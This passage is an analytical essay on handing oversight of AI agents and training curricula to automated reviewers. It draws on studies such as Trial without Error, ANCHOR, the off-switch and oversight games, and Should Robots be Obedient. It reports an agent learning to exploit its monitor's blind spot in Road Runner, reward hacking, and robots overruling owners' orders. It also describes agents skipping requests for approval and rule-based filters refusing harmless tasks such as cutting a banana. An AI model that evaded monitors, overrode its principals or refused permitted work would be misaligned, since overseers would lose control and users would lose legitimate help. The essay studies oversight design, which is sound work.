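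OpenAI's coding agent Codex has both arrangements. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second agent approves or denies actions that would otherwise wait for the user. Routine actions inside the sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, get no review. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often in this mode than under manual approval. The mode leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged, so the drop comes from delegating approvals to the second agent.

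Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction for rewards. At one level of their scale, a model applies human criteria to many answers. At the next, the reward comes from something other than human judgement, such as agreement among the model's own answers. R-Zero's majority vote belongs at the higher of these two levels, and it can reinforce any mistake that most of the answers share.

### Imitating human vetoes

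In an early experiment in delegation, *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues trained agents on three Atari games and declared one outcome in each a catastrophe. For the first 4.5 hours, one of them watched a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty.

A neural network called the Blocker then learned to predict these interventions from the screen and the proposed action. The researchers set it to block uncertain cases, since a false refusal did less harm than a catastrophe. It took over the review for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. The agents didn't choose their own tasks, so the experiment tests handing over the veto of actions, not of tasks.

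| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Blocker did best in Pong and Space Invaders because the catastrophes there were easy to recognise. About 120 examples were enough for Pong. The same Blocker then stopped every attempt by several other agents to cause the catastrophe, including one previously rewarded for causing it.

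The deaths in Road Runner were more varied, and the agent could raise its score by dying. If it died at the right moment, it could repeat part of the first level, where it scored more than on the harder second level. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, and it died almost as often as an agent without oversight. The Blocker presumably failed there because the corner looked different from its training images.

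Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A machine that imitates people also learns their mistakes, though these were quick to fix. The failure is also the closest thing to direct evidence that training can push an agent towards a reviewer's blind spots, as it might push a proposer towards vaguely worded knife tasks.

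The Blocker also had to stay in place, because agents that received the penalty but were not blocked kept causing catastrophes. Even after mastering Pong, an agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 100 games, and it stopped only when the researchers switched off both learning and random variation in its moves. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting why the action was bad because it no longer experienced the consequences.

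### The labour behind an imitation

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time it takes to train a Blocker by multiplying the time per judgement, the number of observations for each catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes needed for training. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours.

The middle number, observations per attempted catastrophe, grows as the agent improves, so a human has to watch for longer to collect the examples the Blocker learns from. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, it produced about 100,000 observations for each attempt. Training the Blocker on that agent would have taken 110 days of uninterrupted watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the estimate was at least a year.

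The same calculation applies to training tasks. If one proposal in 100 is unsuitable and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, collecting 120 vetoes takes 100 hours. If only one in 1,000 is unsuitable, it takes 1,000 hours. The 120 examples were enough to teach the concept of a paddle near the bottom of a screen, which is much simpler than carelessness towards a bystander. As one remedy, Saunders and colleagues suggest having agents seek out catastrophes early, perhaps in simulation, so that the person sees more of them per hour.

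Delegation can still save a lot of work. The 2018 version of *Trial without Error* says that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, while supervising all 5 million frames would have taken 125. (The labelling rate implies 500 hours, unless the two counts use different kinds of frame.)

A program that imitates people can also copy their excess caution. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan describe a program that had learned from human interventions in a driving simulator. It asked for help while the car was driving safely, probably because people tend to step in too early when a hazard is nearby.

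### Following written rules

Written rules avoid much of this labour, because someone can forbid a robot to touch knives without first collecting 120 knife incidents. People can also read the rules and change them. For example, OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation links to the policy that the Codex reviewer follows. That policy covers actions such as sending passwords to untrusted destinations and irreversibly destroying data.

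People wrote the rules for AutoRT's filter, whereas Sermanet and colleagues had models generate theirs. A picture of a chainsaw, for instance, led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." A model then merged the rules, leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with earlier ones. In a further step, it invented a situation in which a rule would give the wrong answer and amended the rule to cover it.

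The best of these constitutions reached 84.3% agreement with people, averaged over two conditions on the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable or unsafe. In the normal condition, the model applied the rules. In the other, the researchers simulated a model that someone had tampered with by telling it to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution.

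| Rules given to the model | Length in characters | Agreement, normal | Agreement, values swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

An ordinary model scored only about four percentage points higher with the longest constitution than with no rules. Even that gain may be overstated, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question. The rules made a much larger difference when the model's values were swapped, which suggests that detailed rules mainly protect against a bad reviewer. The percentages combine missed hazards with false refusals, so they don't show what share of the hazards the model caught, which an overseer would need to know.

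Sermanet and colleagues recommend reviewing a constitution carefully before using it. The longest one is roughly 50,000 words, so a reader could easily miss a bad clause. The 32-rule version scores only two points lower and is 24 times shorter, so it looks like the better choice for anyone who intends to read it.

Rules can also produce silly refusals. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because an egg is a living thing. Some people would agree, which is a reason to give the people affected a say in the rules.

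### A supervisor that gives advice

Shi and colleagues built ANCHOR to supervise self-play, so of the three kinds of delegate, theirs was tested in the setting closest to a self-chosen curriculum. The supervisor is a 30-billion-parameter language model, and no person reviews anything during training. The model reads the proposed task and the solver's plan, reasoning and output, and looks for safety risks, muddled logic and signs of reward hacking. It also receives the share of attempts that the verifier passed. A summary of its comments then goes into the proposer's and solver's instructions for the next step.

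The supervisor's role is therefore advisory. It can mark a plan "retry", but it influences the agents through their instructions and doesn't remove tasks from the pool as a veto would.

Some of the benefit could come from the safety instructions that ANCHOR gives the agents at the start. To check this, Shi and colleagues also trained models with those instructions but no supervisor. The table gives percentages for two of the six models. Lower attack success and higher resistance to reward hacking indicate a safer model.

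| Model and measure | Before self-play | Self-play alone | With fixed instructions | With ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero 8B, attack success | 19.2 | 12.8 | 11.2 | 7.9 |
| R-Zero 8B, resistance | 61.0 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 73.2 |
| Absolute Zero coding 3B, attack success | 15.6 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 22.5 |
| Absolute Zero coding 3B, resistance | 53.7 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 58.5 |

R-Zero 8B improved the most. With the supervisor, it resisted 30 of the 41 bad precedents, more than it had before any self-play. Its average coding score fell by 0.9 points and its mathematics score rose by 0.2, so it became safer with little loss of performance.

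The small coding model was the main disappointment, because its attack success rate stayed well above the untrained model's. Almost all of the gap came from one benchmark, SALAD-Bench, where the rate had risen from 23.0% to 47.1% during self-play and the supervisor brought it down only to 46.3%. On the other two benchmarks, the supervised model was slightly safer than the untrained one.

The supervisor's written rules may also have contributed to the improvement in resistance. They warn against unnecessary freebies, using an unrequested refund as an example, and unjustified refunds are one of the failures measured in the test. But R-Zero 8B also improved on financial advice, from resisting four of ten bad precedents to all ten, so coaching on refunds can't explain the whole result.

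A much larger supervisor, with 235 billion parameters, improved most scores slightly but lowered R-Zero 8B's resistance from 73.2% to 70.7%, a difference of one case. On this evidence, using a larger reviewer is not the obvious next step.

### Which advice mattered, and how much of it

Shi and colleagues also switched off one kind of review at a time. Each number below is the average relative loss across five scores for coding, mathematics and safety.

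| Review removed | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Execution results | 14.3% |
| Reasoning | 6.2% |
| Task proposals | 5.2% |
| Plans | 3.1% |
| Output | 1.7% |

The results do not show that an overseer can safely skip the proposals. The scores combine skill and safety, and the feedback on execution results consists of success statistics for the batch, which mainly help the system set the right difficulty. The supervisor checked proposals only for malicious intent or hidden instructions, which programming exercises rarely contain.

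The researchers then varied the review rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and calculated how much each increase improved the average score. The gain per step peaked at a rate of 0.4 for a seven-billion-parameter coding model and 0.3 for R-Zero 8B. Above those rates, further increases up to 0.8 added little, and increases beyond 0.8 added even less.

This result is useful for advice but doesn't apply to vetoes. ANCHOR's summary applies what the supervisor noticed in some tasks to everything the agents do next, so reviewing 30% of the tasks can influence all of them. A veto stops only a task that the reviewer has read, so at a 30% review rate even a perfect reviewer would let through about 70% of the unsuitable tasks.

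### When the reviewer shares the proposer's mistakes

The argument for delegation is strong where people have stopped paying attention. Anthropic reports that its automated check on Claude Code's actions matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The check caught 89% of the planted dangerous commands, while paid testers refused 13.6% of them. But these commands were obviously dangerous, and someone other than the model under review wrote them. Reviewing a curriculum is harder, and a machine reviewer can fail in ways that its average accuracy doesn't reveal.

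Suppose a proposer's safety training stops it from suggesting 80% of the unsuitable tasks it would otherwise propose, and the reviewer catches 80% of unsuitable tasks. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of those tasks get through. If the reviewer misses exactly the tasks that the proposer failed to recognise, 20% get through, as many as with no reviewer.

Related models probably share mistakes, and they may also score each other leniently. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, even after the researchers controlled for answer quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. This control matters because a simple difference in scores can mix favouritism with real differences in quality, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out.

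A model's review can also depend on who did the work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) examines how a model's judgment of an action changes when the context implies that the model took the action itself. It also cites earlier work in which models corrected an error in someone else's text but missed the same error in their own.

Developers often use related models anyway, because they are readily available. ANCHOR's supervisor and all the models it supervised are Qwen models. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator were part of the same model. The reviewer checked every internal code change, and more than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive, but those reactions don't measure how many defects it missed.

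Choosing a reviewer from another company helps, but it may not be enough. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that two models can agree because they learned from the same material, and proposes testing for dependence in the pattern of their errors. An overseer could test for this by giving the proposer and the reviewer the same set of known bad tasks and counting how many both approve.

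The reviewer should also be independent of whatever scores the solver's answers. If one model does both jobs and favors fluent engineering, it will approve the submarine task and then reward the plans. Withholding information from the judging model can also help. Yang and colleagues describe ZeroGUI, in which a model judges from screenshots whether a computer-use agent succeeded, without seeing the agent's own claim of success.

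### Keeping the reviewer up to date

A fixed reviewer gradually falls behind a changing agent, as the first Road Runner Blocker did. Saunders and colleagues suggest returning to human oversight from time to time to collect fresh labels. But constant retraining could make the reviewer lose its ability to recognize catastrophes. The Blocker avoided this because it stayed fixed, which was its great advantage over the agent. A sensible compromise is to retrain the reviewer periodically and test each version on all the old hazards before using it.

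The fresh labels have to come from outside the loop, because a reviewer that learned only from its own past approvals could not detect mistakes in them. Yang and colleagues warn that a model, its task generator and its evaluator can adapt to one another while performance by any independent standard stalls or declines. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving systems, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that unreliable feedback can steer the process away from its goal.

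### Checking the checker

Someone also has to measure both how often the machine flags acceptable actions and how often it misses bad ones, because a system can look excellent on one measure and mediocre on the other. Anthropic measured both for its automated check, according to figures relayed by the blog gu-log (2026). The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions and missed 6.6% of the cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. The full system wrongly flagged only 0.4% but missed 17%. There were only 52 cases of overstepping, so the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

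The check on ANCHOR's supervisor was weaker. GPT-5.3-Codex rated about 92% of the supervisor's sampled comments as correct. A doctoral student with no stake in the project rated them for safety relevance, usefulness and whether they revealed answers, but not for correctness. Neither review covered the comments on execution results, which had made the most difference.

Xue and colleagues built human checking into the reviewer's training. The reviewer is a program that decides when to call a person to take over from the agent, and the person then rates whether the call was justified. Rating these calls is easier than watching the agent continuously, and people can think before they answer. However, they rate only the calls the program makes, so a dangerous moment when it fails to call anyone gets no such rating.

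A person checking a machine's vetoes can make the same mistake. The Codex reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it reviews, so out of 10,000 it would refuse about 100. At 30 seconds each, someone could read all the refusals in 50 minutes and learn a good deal about false refusals. Any dangerous action that the reviewer missed would be among the 9,900 approvals, which would take more than 80 hours to read.

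## When a review is worth its cost

Reading 80 hours of approvals is worthwhile only if the dangerous actions it catches would have done enough harm to justify the reader's time. Likewise, the benefit of reviewing a training task depends on how likely the task is to be bad and how much harm it could do. That benefit must outweigh the reviewer's time and the loss of good tasks that the reviewer refuses by mistake.

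### What a perfect reviewer adds

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a robot with one possible action and a person who can switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. U is the value of the action to the person, and being switched off has a value of 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows U.

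On its own, the robot can do no better than act if U is positive on average and stop otherwise. This is worth max(E[U], 0), where E stands for the average over everything U might be. If the robot waits, the person lets only good actions through, which is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The value of deferring to the person is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose a household robot proposes a task that has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 50. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. A perfect reviewer would block the bad case, which raises the average to 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the veto adds 5.

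The difference is never negative, for the same reason that free information can't hurt someone who uses it well. It is zero if the robot already knows whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone as long as it is unsure what people want and expects them to choose well. Designers could strengthen this incentive by making the agent less certain than the evidence warrants, but that would make it less useful.

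The value of deferring falls if the person makes mistakes. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the value of deferring is σ²s − |μ|k, where k is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess and s measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as it gets better. If the person presses the switch at random, s is zero and deferring can only lose value. In the paper's example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

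The result also assumes that the game is played once and that asking has no downside. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an Alignment Forum post, relaxes these assumptions. In a game of 100 rounds, a robot told to switch off learns that its proposal was bad, but it stays on because it has 99 more rounds in which to propose something better. Letting the person reply "wait" solves this problem, because "off" then means that no other proposal is worth hearing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) objects more fundamentally that people should be able to redirect an agent even if its code contains errors, whereas in CIRL the agent's willingness to defer depends on its reasoning correctly. For a curriculum, building the veto into the training system is therefore safer than relying on the agent's reasons for accepting it.

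### What a fallible reviewer adds

A real reviewer misses some bad tasks, refuses some good ones and takes time over all of them. Let p be the chance that a task is bad, L the loss if a bad task goes ahead, and G the gain from a good one. Let r be the reviewer's recall, f the share of good tasks refused, and c the cost of one review. Compared with letting every task through, reviewing a task is worth

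pLr − (1 − p)Gf − c

The first term is the harm prevented, the second is the value lost to false refusals, and the third is the reviewer's time. In the robot example, a reviewer with 80% recall and a 5% false refusal rate, whose time is valued at 1 per review, adds 4 − 0.45 − 1 = 2.55. That is about half of what a perfect reviewer who took no time would add.

Review breaks even when p equals (Gf + c) / (Lr + Gf). The table shows how this threshold changes when one input varies and the others stay fixed. All the values are illustrative.

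| Case | Review pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| L = 50, r = 0.8, G = 10, f = 0.05, c = 1 | 3.7% |
| Loss of 5,000 instead of 50 | 0.04% |
| Recall of 40% instead of 80% | 7.3% |
| False refusal rate of 20% instead of 5% | 7.1% |
| Free review instead of a cost of 1 | 1.2% |

The size of the loss matters most, so an overseer who stops reviewing because bad tasks have become rare should first ask how bad the remaining ones could be. In the last row, even a free review does harm if fewer than 1.2% of tasks are bad, because the reviewer loses more value by rejecting good tasks than they save by stopping bad ones.

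Review also stops being worthwhile when p is too high. If p is above G / (G + L), or 16.7% in the first row, unreviewed tasks do more harm than good on average, so the sensible alternative to review is to discard them all unread. Review beats discarding only up to a p of about 44%. With a loss of 5,000, review is the best choice only when p is between 0.04% and 0.84%. Above that, a reviewer with a 20% miss rate lets through too much harm, and it is better to ban the whole type of task, as AutoRT does with its rule against sharp objects.

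These thresholds follow standard reasoning in research on classifiers that can pass a case to a person. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies it to a program that predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. In the paper's main scenario, missing a warm day has a cost of 100, a false alarm 3 and an expert review 1. If the expert is perfect, a prediction of "safe" is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" only when that chance is above 33%. By the same logic, a robot's tasks near a child need much more review than tasks that could only break a cup, so a single review rate for all its tasks would be wasteful.

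A risk estimate built from six signals identified the program's errors slightly better than the program's own confidence did. But it cost more overall, 0.567 a day compared with 0.416, mostly because it sent 44% of days to the expert instead of 31%. A simple, well-calibrated measure of risk may therefore be good enough for an overseer.

The formula uses a fixed recall, but recall probably falls as the reviewer's workload grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending more actions for approval can make a system less safe. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tasks are bad, and the 300 that look riskiest include 8 of them. A reviewer who reads only those 300 with 80% recall catches about six. If reading all 1,000 lowers recall to 50%, the reviewer catches five and does more than three times the work.

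### When obedience costs more than it saves

Review assumes that the person should have the last word. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot would serve its owner better by overruling an order. In the paper's model, the owner orders an action in every round and sometimes picks the wrong one. Actions have several features, such as speed or tidiness, and the robot doesn't know how much the owner cares about each feature. It estimates this from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best on that estimate. The "autonomy advantage" is the extra reward it earns over a robot that always obeys.

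If the robot's model of its owner is correct, the best version of this robot never does worse on average than the obedient one. The two behave identically only if the owner never makes a mistake. Many flawed orders reveal more about the owner's wishes than the latest order alone. If an owner who always tells the robot to put knives in a high drawer absent-mindedly asks it to leave one on the counter, the robot can work out that she would prefer the drawer. Owners who make more mistakes have more to gain in the end, but the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

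This result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the owner cares about. In simulations with ten features, a robot whose model lacked some of them obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than the obedient robot. Suppose the household robot's model covers speed and tidiness but not whether a child can reach the drawer. Orders to use the high drawer look like mistakes to the robot, since the low one is quicker and just as tidy. More orders won't correct this, because no combination of speed and tidiness can explain them.

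Milli and colleagues suggest a test for features missing from a robot's model of human preferences. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action with that order as its only evidence. A robot using their estimation method almost always follows a single order if any preferences within the model could justify it. Frequent mismatches therefore suggest that features are missing, in which case the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

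The procedure is a simple form of earned autonomy, in which the agent gets more freedom only after its model passes a test. But the agent can learn from ten orders only about the concerns that affect them, so a grandchild who visits once a month might never come up. Vetoes have the same problem, because an agent that may ignore the vetoes it can't explain will tend to ignore the ones that reflect something its model lacks, which are the ones it most needs.

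### Leaving it to the agent to ask

In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), a trained agent and a person both decide when a review takes place. At each step, the agent proposes an action and chooses either to "play" (go ahead) or to "ask". At the same time, the person chooses to "trust" or to "oversee". The person can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the person oversees. If the agent plays, the person has no veto. Overman and Bayati exclude overrides to model situations in which forcing an intervention is impossible or too expensive.

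Their local alignment theorem gives conditions under which more autonomy is harmless. It assumes that the game has a potential, a shared score that changes by exactly as much as one side's payoff whenever that side alone changes its behaviour. It also assumes that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked. Under these conditions, if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the person doesn't lose.

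Giving the agent and the person identical payoffs is the simplest way to meet both conditions, but it makes the theorem almost true by definition. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the payoffs differ. If each side has private costs or benefits of up to κ per step, the person can lose up to 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. In an experiment with unequal costs, κ was 0.5, so with the paper's γ of 0.99 the bound allows a loss of up to 200, four times the experiment's penalty for an unsafe action.

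A separate theorem concerns the least oversight that is still safe. Both sides share a payoff with a penalty for unsafe actions and smaller penalties for asking and overseeing. The theorem assumes that at least one pair of strategies avoids every unsafe action. It shows that in a safe pair with the lowest oversight penalty, neither side can reduce that penalty further by changing its own strategy without giving up safety. Minimal oversight is therefore compatible with safety in principle. However, "safe" means avoiding a list of actions that people have specified in advance, so the theorem doesn't cover hazards missing from the list.

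Overman and Bayati first tried the method in a small grid world. They trained an agent to reach a goal by the quickest route, then put lava across the route in three places. The overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way, so an intervention only replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. By trial and error, the agent learned when to ask and the overseer learned when to oversee. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, and the share of steps with an intervention fell from about half to 28%. The agent stepped in lava while learning, which is acceptable in a simulation but not where a mistake could injure someone.

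The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks, such as giving party guests access to a smart lock. Copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played both the agent and the human. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the simulated human chose to oversee at 99.8% and 2.7%, respectively.

The smart-lock task shows why selective asking works best. The user didn't specify which invitation to use or when access should end, so two steps are risky. Never asking earns −32 on average, because the agent will probably let in the wrong people or give them access for too long. Asking at every step earns about −18, because each question costs 6 in total and most are pointless. Asking only at the two risky steps earns about 11 if the costs are counted in the same way. (The paper gives 21, but appears to leave out half of the interaction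 costs and the chance that the task is halted.)

These results don't show that people would oversee this well. The designers set the rewards so that selective oversight would score best, and overseeing a risky step always prevented the violation, as if the reviewer never missed one. The prompts also told both models to be careful with ambiguous or risky steps, and the agent already asked at about 85% of the risky steps before training, so most of what it learned was when not to ask.

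### When the agent knows more than the reviewer

An agent may know something about a task that its reviewer doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has a program for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer is old or new, and the assistant knows which type the program was written for. Running a matching program has a payoff of 3 on an old computer and 5 on a new one. A program written for new computers crashes an old one, for a payoff of -5, and a program written for old computers fails harmlessly on a new one, for a payoff of -1.

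If the assistant always asks but can't say which program it has, the user's best policy is to refuse on an old computer and agree on a new one. All four combinations of computer and program are equally likely, so the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old programs without asking and asks only about modern ones, the average rises to 1.75, because the user no longer blocks old programs that would have worked. So even an agent with exactly the user's goals sometimes does better by not asking. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the user more information can make an optimal agent defer less often.

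This argument for skipping review depends on shared goals, which an overseer can't assume in an agent trained on a learnability reward. The argument also no longer holds if the assistant can tell the user which program it has. For a curriculum, it is therefore better for the proposer to send what it knows along with the task than to decide which tasks need review.

Sharing information helps only if the reviewer acts on it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator can't see this. The grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects going ahead to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. She would step in only if she thought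 the chance was above about 34%.

Asking costs 100, and the robot expects her to approve anyway, so it doesn't ask and the shelf collapses. If they had agreed that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would have known to stop it as soon as it asked. Tong therefore suggests making such questions credible or rare. Users who approve almost all of Claude Code's requests have little reason to treat any one of them as a warning.

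### When the task changes the agent

None of these models covers a decision that changes the agent itself. Overman and Bayati keep the underlying agent fixed, and Tong leaves lasting effects as an open problem. A training task can alter everything the agent does afterwards, and so affect nearly every term in the break-even formula.

The loss grows because a bad habit does harm each time the agent uses it. If a bad task causes a loss of 500 over the agent's lifetime instead of 50, the threshold in the first row of the table falls from 3.7% to about 0.4%. A useful skill lasts too, so a false refusal could also cause a larger loss. If both L and G are ten times as large, the threshold is about 1.5%, and the reviewer's accuracy matters far more than their time. But the proposer can usually replace a refused task with a similar one, so a single mistaken veto probably does little harm. The harm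 is much greater if the reviewer keeps refusing the same type of task and the agent never learns the skill.

Recall may be much lower for training tasks, since even ordinary programming exercises made some models less safe, so these larger losses may not justify reviewing almost everything. If a reviewer refuses 5% of the tasks with harmful side effects and 5% of the harmless ones, the review is no better than refusing tasks at random and isn't worth doing, however large the loss.

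In that case, the money is better spent on testing the agent after each update and restoring an earlier version if its behaviour has got worse. Suppose the tests catch 90% of harmful changes before the agent is used, and restoring the old version costs 5. The expected loss from a bad task then falls from 500 to 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 5 = 54.5, and the threshold for reading tasks returns to about 3.4%. Good tests can justify a lower review rate, but only for the kinds of harm they measure.

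The formula also treats each task separately, although an approved task can lead to others, as in Absolute Zero's task pool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a cost model in which unreviewed errors spread similarly, so each does more harm as the share of unreviewed actions grows. If an unreviewed action initially does about a third as much harm as a review costs, total cost is lowest when 78% of actions go unreviewed. If it does 80% as much, the figure drops to 8%, and if it does more harm than a review costs, everything should be reviewed. Without the spreading, reviewing nothing would minimize total cost in the first two cases. The model assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, so it probably overstates the benefit of reviewing more.

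The hardest number to obtain is p, because an overseer has to estimate it from past reviews while the curriculum keeps moving on to new types of task. Yu and colleagues faced a similar problem when they applied their river program to ten new locations. They had set its estimated chance of error to at least 50% whenever conditions differed too much from its training data. The program flagged every case at all ten locations, so the expert had to review everything. This policy had the lowest cost at eight of them, but only if the expert never made a mistake and had unlimited time. A curriculum that works well constantly produces unfamiliar tasks, so the review rate might never fall under the same rule.

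## What a clean record does and does not prove

An overseer who wants to stop reviewing some kind of task will usually point out that the reviewer has read hundreds of proposals and found nothing wrong. That is a good reason to stop only if five things are true.

1. The tasks reviewed so far have all been acceptable.
2. The reviewer would have noticed any that weren't.
3. Future tasks will resemble past ones.
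4. The agent will behave the same way when nobody reviews its tasks.
5. The remaining risk is tolerable.

The record also has to cover every task the agent proposed, not just the ones it trained on. A robot may have gone a month without an accident because a reviewer refused ten bad tasks, and no one will refuse such tasks once review ends.

### What 300 good tasks can show

Suppose a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen proposals from a household robot and finds them all acceptable. If 1% of the robot's proposals were bad, the chance of 300 good ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make that run less likely, so 1% is the upper limit on the rate of bad proposals at 95% confidence.

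For n clean tasks, the limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is close to 3/n when n is above about 30, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials.

The rule also gives the number of clean tasks an overseer needs to see. In the earlier example, where a bad task caused a loss of 50, review was worthwhile only if more than 3.7% of tasks were bad. About 80 clean tasks would show that the rate is below this, and reading them would take 40 minutes at 30 seconds each. With a loss of 5,000, the threshold was 0.0375%, so the overseer would need 8,000 clean tasks, or about 67 hours of reading. One bad task among the original 300 would raise the upper limit on the rate from 1%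 to about 1.6%.

The limit applies to the whole mixture of tasks. If only 30 of the 300 tasks involved sharp objects, the limit for tasks of that kind is about 10%.

The rule also assumes that each task is a separate piece of evidence, but a proposer that draws on its own earlier tasks tends to produce groups of similar ones. If the 300 tasks were variations on 30 ideas, and the variations on each idea were either all good or all bad, the limit would again be about 10%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

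### What the overseer believed beforehand

The rule of three does not account for what the overseer knew before the review. A Bayesian calculation includes that knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible rate of bad tasks, and then uses the results of the review to update those probabilities.

Suppose the overseer starts by treating every rate of bad tasks from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean tasks, the expected rate is 1/(n + 2), and the chance that the next m tasks will all be acceptable is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300 clean tasks, the expected rate is 0.33%, so the next task is 99.7% likely to be acceptable. But the chance that the next 300 will all be acceptable is about 50%, and for the next 8,000 it is under 4%.

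Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same even odds for safety-critical software. If an assessor has no useful prior beliefs, a program that has run for some time without failing has a 50% chance of running for as long again without failing. Aviation rules required catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, such an assessor would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, more than 100,000 years.

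A strong prior reduces the testing needed, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior. In another of their examples, a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but there is time to test it for only a thousand. A clean test is enough only if the assessor gave the program almost an even chance of lasting that long before the test.

Few assessors can justify a complete prior, so conservative Bayesian inference lets them state only the beliefs they have evidence for. The calculation covers every prior that fits those beliefs and gives the worst result (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*). *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses a simple version in which the assessor states only how likely a claimed failure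 rate is to be correct.

Suppose an overseer is 80% sure that at most 0.01% of the robot's tasks are bad, but has no idea what the rate is if that belief is wrong. Before any review, the worst-case expected rate is 0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 20%. After 300 clean tasks, the worst-case expected rate falls to about 0.04%, close to the tolerable rate for a loss of 5,000.

Someone who instead began with all rates equally likely would need about 16,000 clean tasks to become 80% sure of the same claim. Engineers can sometimes justify a strong prior by analysing the code or pointing to a careful development process. An overseer would probably not have comparable evidence about a proposer trained on a learnability reward.

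Self-driving cars raise the same problem. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites an estimate that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that it is as safe as the average American driver. Someone already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the average driver would need 69 million such miles.

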